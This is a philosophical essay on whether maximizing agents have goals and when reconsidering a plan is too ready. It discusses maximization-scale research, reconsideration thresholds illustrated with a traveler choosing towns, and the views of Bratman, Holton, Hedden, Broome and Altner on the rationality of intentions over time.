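If maximizers have no goals, we might expect people who always want the best to be less committed to what they choose. Surveys seem to offer a way to check this. In 2002, the psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues published the Maximization Scale, a questionnaire that treats maximizing as a personality trait. People rate how much they agree with 13 statements. Some are about having high standards ("I never settle for second best"), some about searching for alternatives (scanning other channels while watching a program), and some about finding decisions difficult (struggling to shop for a friend). Researchers add up the ratings and call high scorers maximizers and low scorers satisficers.

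In the original studies, high scorers reported more regret, perfectionism and depression than low scorers, and less happiness and optimism. They sometimes get better results. Nathan Cheek and Schwartz, in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, cite a study of college seniors looking for work, in which high scorers found jobs that paid about $7,500 a year more on average. But studies have often found high scorers less satisfied with their decisions.

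The total score for maximizing combines attitudes that need not go together. When Nenkov and colleagues analyzed answers from more than 5,000 people in 2008, those who had trouble deciding reported more regret and depression, but high standards were unrelated to depression, happiness or satisfaction with life. Other researchers responded by writing new questionnaires, and by 2016 there were eleven. Some measure almost entirely high standards. Another, the Maximization Inventory, covers searching and difficulty deciding but, oddly for a measure of maximizing, not wanting the best.

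Cheek and Schwartz propose defining maximizing as having the goal of choosing the best option and searching through alternatives to find it. They treat difficulty and regret as possible causes or effects of maximizing. On this definition, part of the original scale measures something other than maximizing, so its links with unhappiness may have little to do with wanting the best.

Lai (2010), in *Maximizing without difficulty*, had reached a similar conclusion in Norway. Hardly any of the business students who took the original questionnaire scored as maximizers, although many thought of themselves that way. The students found many of the statements too trivial or irrelevant to their lives. Lai wrote a five-statement version about searching and high standards and gave it to two general-population samples of 1,203 and 2,003 people. High scorers were now slightly more optimistic than low scorers,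 with correlations of 0.13 and 0.07. The correlation with regret was 0.16 in the larger sample but only 0.03 in the smaller one. All of these correlations are weak, and even at 0.16, differences in one score account for less than 3 percent of the variation in the other.

### Commitment and confidence among high scorers

Several studies suggest that high scorers on the original scale avoid committing themselves. Sparks, Ehrlinger and Eibach (2012), as summarized in Kim and Miller's *Vulnerable maximizers* (2017), found that maximizers do not easily commit to a final choice and prefer to be able to change their minds. Kim and Miller also cite a study of shoppers under time pressure, in which maximizers were more interested than satisficers in reversing a purchase.

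Maximizing does not always leave people dissatisfied. Cheek and Schwartz describe a 2015 study by Shiner in which maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers after decisions they could not reverse, but more satisfied after decisions they could, at least in the short term. They also report that Ma and Roese created a "maximizing mind-set" in experiments by encouraging people to compare options and look for the best, and that this made people more likely to regret, return or exchange the products they chose. Because the researchers created the mind-set themselves, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that looking for the best can weaken commitment.

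However, some of the correlations are partly built into the questionnaires. The original scale includes the statement that it is right to look out for a better job however satisfied one is with the present one. A version for romantic relationships includes a question about whether people constantly compare their partner with other possible partners, and high scorers on that version report investing less in their relationships. But someone who says she constantly compares her partner with others has already said that she is not fully committed, so it is unsurprising that high scores go with weaker commitment.

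Kim and Miller tested how well people's confidence in a choice holds up after bad news. They asked 99 people to choose one of six equally attractive computer mice and rate how much they liked it from 1 to 9. The participants then read a negative review of their chosen mouse and rated it again. The average rating fell from 7.62 to 6.16. Ratings fell somewhat more among high scorers on the original scale, but the correlation was only 0.17 and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The correlation was 0.25 for the statements about difficulty and only 0.02 for those about high standards. People with higher standards liked their mouse slightly more than others did, even after the bad review.

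In a later study, Kim and Miller separately measured people's desire for the best, their habit of searching and their difficulty in deciding. Ratings fell by 2.65 points among people who found the choice difficult and by 1.34 among those who found it easier. Neither wanting the best nor searching widely made a significant difference. The original scale's link with shaky confidence therefore seems to come mainly from difficulty in deciding.

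A drop in liking is also a poor measure of readiness to switch. A bad review is evidence that the mouse is worse than it seemed, so anyone might reasonably like it less. The traveler's problem arises when nothing is wrong with the Riviera but somewhere better becomes available. To test that, researchers would have to offer people a slightly better mouse and see who wanted to switch.

Even a clear result would concern a personality trait and not the maximizer of decision theory, which need not find decisions difficult, dwell on regret or have high standards in any particular part of life. That maximizer also weighs the cost of searching. In the earlier example, it pays 2 to see each offer and accepts the first one worth at least 80 out of 100. A person who turns down an offer of 90 because she never settles for second best will pay 2 for another look, although its expected benefit is only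 0.5. She might well score higher on the scale than the maximizer.

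## When reconsidering is too ready

Someone looks for alternatives too readily if she keeps searching when the expected gain isn't worth the time or effort. We might also complain that a person rethinks her choice whenever an alternative turns up, or that she changes it for very little gain. Any one of these complaints can apply to an agent without the others.

### Looking, reopening and changing

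How readily an agent gives up a goal depends on how often it looks for alternatives, its override threshold, and how much better an alternative must prove before the agent revises the goal. Imagine four travelers on the Riviera, at 10 a day, who can all move for free.

| Traveler | Looks for other towns | Reopens the question if a town looks better by more than | Leaves if it proves better by more than |
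|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Every morning | 0 | 0 |
| Bea | On Wednesdays | 0 | 0 |
| Clara | Every morning | 3 | 0 |
| Dora | Every morning | 0 | 3 |

Anna differs from each of the others in only one respect. If Rome is available on Monday at 11 a day, Anna leaves and the others stay. Bea stays because she has not heard about Rome, Clara because she has not thought about it, and Dora because she has thought about it and wants a bigger improvement.

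As long as first impressions are accurate, Clara and Dora always make the same moves, though Dora spends more time thinking. Their moves can differ when first impressions are wrong. If a town looks worth 12 but is really worth 15, Clara ignores it and Dora goes. If a town looks worth 14 but is really worth 12, both think again, but Clara goes and Dora stays. So Dora may reconsider too readily and Clara may revise too readily, even if they have spent every holiday in the same towns.

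### A fixed threshold

Suppose a traveler hears of every offer, judges each one accurately, and switches only when she would gain more than a fixed amount t a day. She never stays more than t a day below the best current offer, because she would have switched to it. If t is 0, she always has the best current offer, and she is a maximizer.

The table applies this rule to the earlier week of daily offers, which rise from 10 on the first day to 16 on the seventh.

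| t | Towns she stays in | Total for the week | Furthest below the day's best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 91 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 88 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 82 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 70 | 6 |

With a little resistance (t = 1), she makes half as many moves and gives up only 3 of the 91. Nobody can lead her in circles, because each move improves her position by more than t.

These results fit the view that having a goal is a matter of degree. The most she can lose per day grows steadily with t. Zero is the only value that stands out, because a traveler with t at 0 has no resistance. If we drew the line at 1 instead, a traveler who would leave for a gain of 0.99 would have no goal, while one who required 1.01 would have one.

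However, a high t is not the same as a firm goal, because it also applies in a town she reached by mistake. A better measure of how firmly she holds a goal, which also comes in degrees, is how much adopting it adds to her resistance to leaving. If she would leave such a town for any gain above 1, but would leave the Riviera, which she chose as her goal, only for a gain above 3, then adopting the goal has added 2 to her resistance.

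A single number is also too simple to describe people. Holton and colleagues note that people respond more to setbacks in their current goal than to improvements in the alternatives.

The size of a threshold also depends on the scale of utility, but Cariani considers this a minor problem, because we can let the threshold change with the scale. We can also compare the threshold with differences between the agent's utilities. If Rome has a utility of 11 and going home has 4, a threshold of 3 is three sevenths of the difference, and this fraction is the same on every scale. We still can't use it to judge whether she is more committed than someone else, because we have no common unit for two people's utilities.

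### Checking one respect at a time

Cariani thinks a threshold on overall value has a worse defect. Deliberating about two towns mostly means working out how desirable each is overall. If Clara has to do that to find out whether Rome is better by 3, she has already done nearly all the deliberation her threshold was supposed to spare her.

He proposes that an agent look instead at the separate factors that make an option desirable, which he calls "determinants", and only at those it can check for free or almost for free. The agent reconsiders when, for at least one such factor,

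value of the rival in this respect − value of the current choice in this respect > threshold for this respect

Each factor has its own threshold. Tileworld's override rule is the special case in which points are the only factor. The agent doesn't have to make its decisions by scoring factors. It could have desires of any complexity and keep a rough model of them, which it uses only to decide when to think again. Cariani takes this idea from methods for explaining opaque machine-learning systems, in which a simpler program approximates the system's behavior.

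Suppose the traveler cares about weather, food and company, and a town's value is the sum of the three. She can look up weather and food in a guidebook, but she has to phone all her friends to learn about company. She sets a threshold of 2 for weather and 2 for food.

| Town | Weather | Food | Company | Total | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riviera | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | Has settled on it |
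| Malta | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 | Reconsiders and goes |
| Naples | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | Reconsiders and stays |
| Palermo | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | Does not reconsider |
| Pisa | 4 | 3 | 9 | 16 | Does not reconsider |

Suppose she hears of these towns one at a time while on the Riviera. She is right to reconsider when she hears of Malta. Naples is a false alarm, because its food makes her phone her friends and she learns that none of them will be there. She misses Palermo, although it is better than Malta, because its advantage is split between weather and food and neither gain exceeds 2. She misses Pisa because its only advantage is in something she hasn't checked.

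The two missed opportunities differ in how large they can be. The small gains she misses in weather and food can total at most 4 a day, the sum of the two thresholds, but there is no limit to what she can miss in company. With a fixed threshold of 3 on the total, she would have caught both Palermo and Pisa, but she would have had to phone her friends about every town.

Lowering both thresholds to 1 would catch Palermo but also cause more false alarms. She would do better to add weather and food and reconsider when the sum rises by more than 2. Malta and Palermo would pass this test, with gains of 3 and 4, and Naples would fail it, with a gain of 2. Cariani allows for richer factors of this kind. But when a choice has thirty factors instead of three, adding them up means deliberating again.

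Cariani also has the agent compare an option only with its settled answer to the same question. The traveler can compare a town in Sicily with the Riviera because both are places to spend the week. An interview in Oslo on Wednesday answers a different question, about work, and if she has no settled answer to that question, the override will not lead her to consider the interview. Cariani expects new questions to come up through ordinary planning. If the question about work doesn't, she may go to the beach and miss the interview.

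Cariani's rule is a plausible design for an agent for which thinking takes a lot of effort, though he has not tested it and calls for simulations that compare it with its rivals. The rule leaves open how high the thresholds should be. Also, the traveler in the original case knows without effort that Rome is worth 11. Cariani's formal version allows overall desirability to be the only factor. In that case, his rule becomes a fixed threshold, and we still need a way to choose its value.

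### Habits that serve an agent well

One way to choose a habit of reconsidering is by how well it serves people in the long run, which is how Bratman assesses such habits in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He is answering the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given one's current beliefs. An agent whose intentions were only interim reports would have no reason to resist changing them when its view changed.

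In one of Bratman's examples, someone has decided to go to the theater and learns on the way that she could hear a string quartet instead. Stopping to reconsider would take time and might upset her other plans. Even if reconsidering would change her mind, the improvement might not be worth the trouble. She usually can't deliberate about whether to deliberate, so she relies on habit.

Suppose she faces ten such evenings a year and loses 2 each time she stops to think. On eight evenings she would keep her plan, and on two she would find an option worth 5 more. If she always reconsiders, she loses 20 and gains 10, so she ends the year 10 worse off than if she never does. A habit of carrying on is therefore better, although she misses a net gain of 3 on each of those two evenings. On Bratman's view, she is reasonable to carry on even then, because she is acting on a reasonable habit. If she lost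 only 0.5 each time she stopped to think, always reconsidering would leave her 5 better off, and the same habit would be too stubborn.

Bratman also considers how a habit of reconsidering affects cooperation. A friend is more willing to cross town for lunch with someone who rarely rethinks her appointments, and a writer can more easily justify a year of dull research if she knows she won't reconsider the whole project at the first excuse.

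This standard gives "too ready" a clear meaning, but it is open to an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against a similar theory in ethics. Rule utilitarians judge acts by general rules and judge the rules by their consequences. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has the best consequences, but breaking one particular promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would do more good than keeping it. Smart thought that someone who cares about consequences and still keeps the promise is guilty of "rule-worship". Similarly, a person who adopted a habit because it gets her what she wants seems foolish to follow it when she can see that this time it won't.

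Bratman accepts the point and restricts his theory. If it is obvious to someone that reconsidering would be worth the trouble, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment, she must reconsider, however good her habits are. Habits decide only the less obvious cases. The restriction is sensible, but it doesn't help the traveler. She can see that Rome is better and would lose nothing by thinking it over and moving, so by Bratman's standard she must reopen the question. Likewise, a maximizer that deliberates instantly and always judges correctly would never, by this standard, be too ready to reconsider when an improvement is obvious.

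Bratman conjectures that the restriction does not apply to someone designing an artificial agent. The designer can give the machine whatever strategy works best overall, even if it sometimes makes the machine pass up an obvious improvement. She is not in the awkward position of justifying a habit by its results while ignoring the results of following it today.

### Weakness of will

The restriction makes an exception for people with reason to distrust their own judgment, and temptation often gives people such a reason. Richard Holton, in a *Bibliography* of his own writings, argues that philosophers misdescribe weakness of will when they define it, as they usually do, as acting against one's better judgment, because temptation tends to change that judgment. A smoker who has resolved to quit may decide at a party that one cigarette would be fine, and if she then smokes it, she is doing what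 she currently thinks best. For Holton, her failing is an "over-ready revision" of what she had intended.

He thinks a resolution includes both an intention to do something and a second intention not to let the first be deflected. A smoker who has resolved not to smoke can refuse a cigarette at a party without acting against her judgment, because she need not form a judgment about whether to smoke it. If she reconsidered, she would decide to smoke, so she is right not to reconsider.

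According to *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007), Holton counts a change of plan as weak only if the agent should not have made it in the circumstances. That condition is reasonable, but it means we can't use weakness of will to discover when people ought to hold firm, because we need to know that before we can call a change weak. Holton draws on Bratman here, though a review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that they disagree about when it is rational to reconsider a resolution.

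Unlike the smoker, the traveler who leaves for Rome has clear judgment and will not regret her choice. She would have said at home that Rome was better, and she will still say so after the holiday. If she resolved to ignore offers like this one, leaving breaks her resolution, but it is doubtful that she should have kept it. A maximizer that never makes resolutions can't be weak-willed in Holton's sense, because it has no resolution to break.

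### Whether adopting a goal gives a reason to keep it

The traveler would have a better defense if adopting the Riviera as her goal had given her a reason to stay. Suppose this reason counts for 2 a day. Staying would then have 12 in its favor and Rome only 11.

But people could then create reasons whenever they liked. A traveler who adopted a dismal town worth 6 would acquire a reason to turn down one worth 7, even though she had no good reason to choose the dismal town. Someone who decided on a whim to spend her savings on lottery tickets would have more reason to buy them than before. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and Bratman suspects that it undermines any theory on which intentions deserve to persist simply because they are intentions. His own theory avoids it by justifying a habit of not reconsidering by what the habit does for the agent over time. That justification doesn't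 require a new reason in favor of the plan itself.

The objection rules out only a reason that comes merely from having adopted the goal. It does not apply to reasons that come from arrangements, such as a boat the traveler has already hired. The objection is strongest once someone has reopened the question. If a friend asks the traveler why she is choosing the Riviera over Rome, "because I chose it last month" sounds like a refusal to think.

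Hinchman (2017) finds a puzzle even when nobody reconsiders. A person can rationally follow through on an intention that she would abandon if she thought again, even though her present view ought to decide what is rational for her now. He answers that someone who forms an intention expects her later self to be "swept along" by understanding her life as a story. That fits the woman who has walked most of the coast and wants to finish, but it fits a week on the beach less well, unless the traveler sees the week as a story that moving to Rome would spoil.

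Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, doubts that intentions deserve much protection. He imagines deciding on Paris for a December vacation after concluding that several destinations would be equally good. The ticket has to wait until payday. In the meantime, three rules might apply:

- Do not be too quick to reconsider Paris.
- Do not drop Paris without reconsidering it.
- Do not drop Paris merely because you have reconsidered it.

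Tenenbaum argues that only the rule against quick reconsidering is defensible, and that the best reason for it is that human thinking is limited. On his view, someone who switched to an equally good destination before payday would not be irrational just for switching. If he is right, there is even less reason to criticize a traveler who switches to a better one.

### Rational requirements over time

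Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, goes further and denies that what someone ought to think now depends directly on what she thought before. He describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, while a roomful of physicists who disagree with one another do not. The contrast suggests, against Hedden's view, that people must be consistent with their earlier selves but need not be with their colleagues.

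Hedden explains the contrast differently. The physicists may disagree because they have different evidence. Frank has the same evidence all day, so the same attitude is right for him all day, and the attitude he holds must be wrong for most of the day. We can criticize him for what he believes at lunch without needing a rule against having changed his mind since breakfast.

In one argument, Hedden imagines a machine that destroys a woman in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we can work out what each copy ought to believe just from the evidence she has now, so what is rational for someone apparently does not depend on who she was earlier.

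That paper concerns only beliefs, but Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* (2015) defends a more general view. Its central claim, quoted in Lenman's review *Reasons without Humans*, is that "All requirements of rationality are synchronic." A synchronic requirement concerns a single time, while a diachronic one concerns how a person's attitudes at different times fit together. Goals look like an obvious counterexample. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a student who wants a bachelor's degree and has to choose a subject and stay with it long enough to meet the requirements. Hedden can reply that at each moment she has a reason to continue, because she still wants the degree and knows that switching would delay it.

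If Hedden is right, an agent that reconsiders readily can go wrong only in what it does now, by wasting time on thinking again or by choosing an option it ranks lower. The traveler makes neither mistake when she leaves for Rome. The view is harder to accept in the case of the graduate. Her ranking permitted each of her two switches, but together they left her with a career she ranked below her first one. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any synchronic requirement. If the graduate did anything irrational, she seems to have broken a requirement of this kind.

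*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) raises another objection. It argues that people must fill in the details of their partial plans, and that this is a requirement on reasoning over time. The requirement would apply to a traveler who intended all year to visit Rome but never chose a train, though it would not limit how often she could change her destination.

John Broome holds a milder view than Hedden's. According to Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, Broome accepts that someone who intends to do something must go on intending it unless she reconsiders, comes to believe she has done it, or comes to believe she can't. This rules out simply losing an intention, which Broome regards as a kind of forgetting. But reconsidering is enough to release her, and Broome sets no limit on how often she may do it. Maximizers meet this requirement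 because they reconsider, by comparing their options, before they switch.

Altner replies with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, about a French student during the Second World War who must choose between joining the Free French and looking after an aging mother. Altner calls the student Paula. She has no common measure for the two options. In the morning she decides to fight. By evening she feels she is abandoning her mother, so she reconsiders and decides to stay. The next day she feels she is betraying her ideals and reconsiders again. She could go on until she has lost the chance to do either. She has met Broome's requirement because she reconsidered every time, yet something has clearly gone wrong.

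Broome could say that Paula should notice how much she loses by deliberating so much and resolve to stop. Altner answers that she should not resolve to stop no matter what happens, because her mother might suddenly become much sicker. Paula also can't list in advance everything that would justify thinking again.

His own proposal tests new information against the original decision. Someone should reconsider if and only if two conditions hold:

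- What she has learned suggests to her that there is a problem with her intention.
- If she had expected it when she first deliberated, she would have reached a different conclusion about what she ought to do.

Suppose Sam decides in the morning to have one glass of wine at dinner, knowing that after the first glass he will think a second is a good idea. When he does think so, he has learned nothing new, so he should not reopen the question. If the host unexpectedly opens a rare Bordeaux, he may have to. Paula is surprised the first time she regrets leaving her mother, and the first time she regrets not fighting. When she decides for a third time, she can take both regrets into account. If she then chooses to fight and feels the same regret again, she has no new reason to reconsider, but a sharp decline in her mother's health would give her one.

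This account explains well what is wrong with Paula's later changes of mind and why her first two seem more forgivable. Someone who sides with Hedden could still say that Paula's mistake lies in the present. By the third evening she knows that if she reopens the question she will probably end up doing neither, and she can see for herself whether her mother is worse. Altner answers that she would then have to keep checking whether to reconsider, which is tiring and leaves the matter unsettled. This is persuasive for people, who tire, but less so for an agent that could check instantly.

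Altner's test is also hard to apply when an experience changes what a person values. He discusses Ann, who plans to travel the world when her child is a year old but may by then care more about staying in one place. If she thought this change was unlikely and it happens anyway, she should reconsider. Altner suspects she could not coherently have made the plan if she was sure she would stop valuing travel altogether. He does not offer a general method for weighing present values against future ones.

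Maximizers can usually pass the test. A maximizer that reconsidered every morning without any news would fail it, but would keep its aim as long as it still ranked that aim first. When something better turns up, knowing about it would have changed the original decision, so Altner requires the maximizer to reconsider. The same holds for the traveler if she chose the Riviera without knowing that Rome would be available. Had she expected the offer, an advantage of 1 a day would have been enough for her to conclude that she ought to go to Rome.
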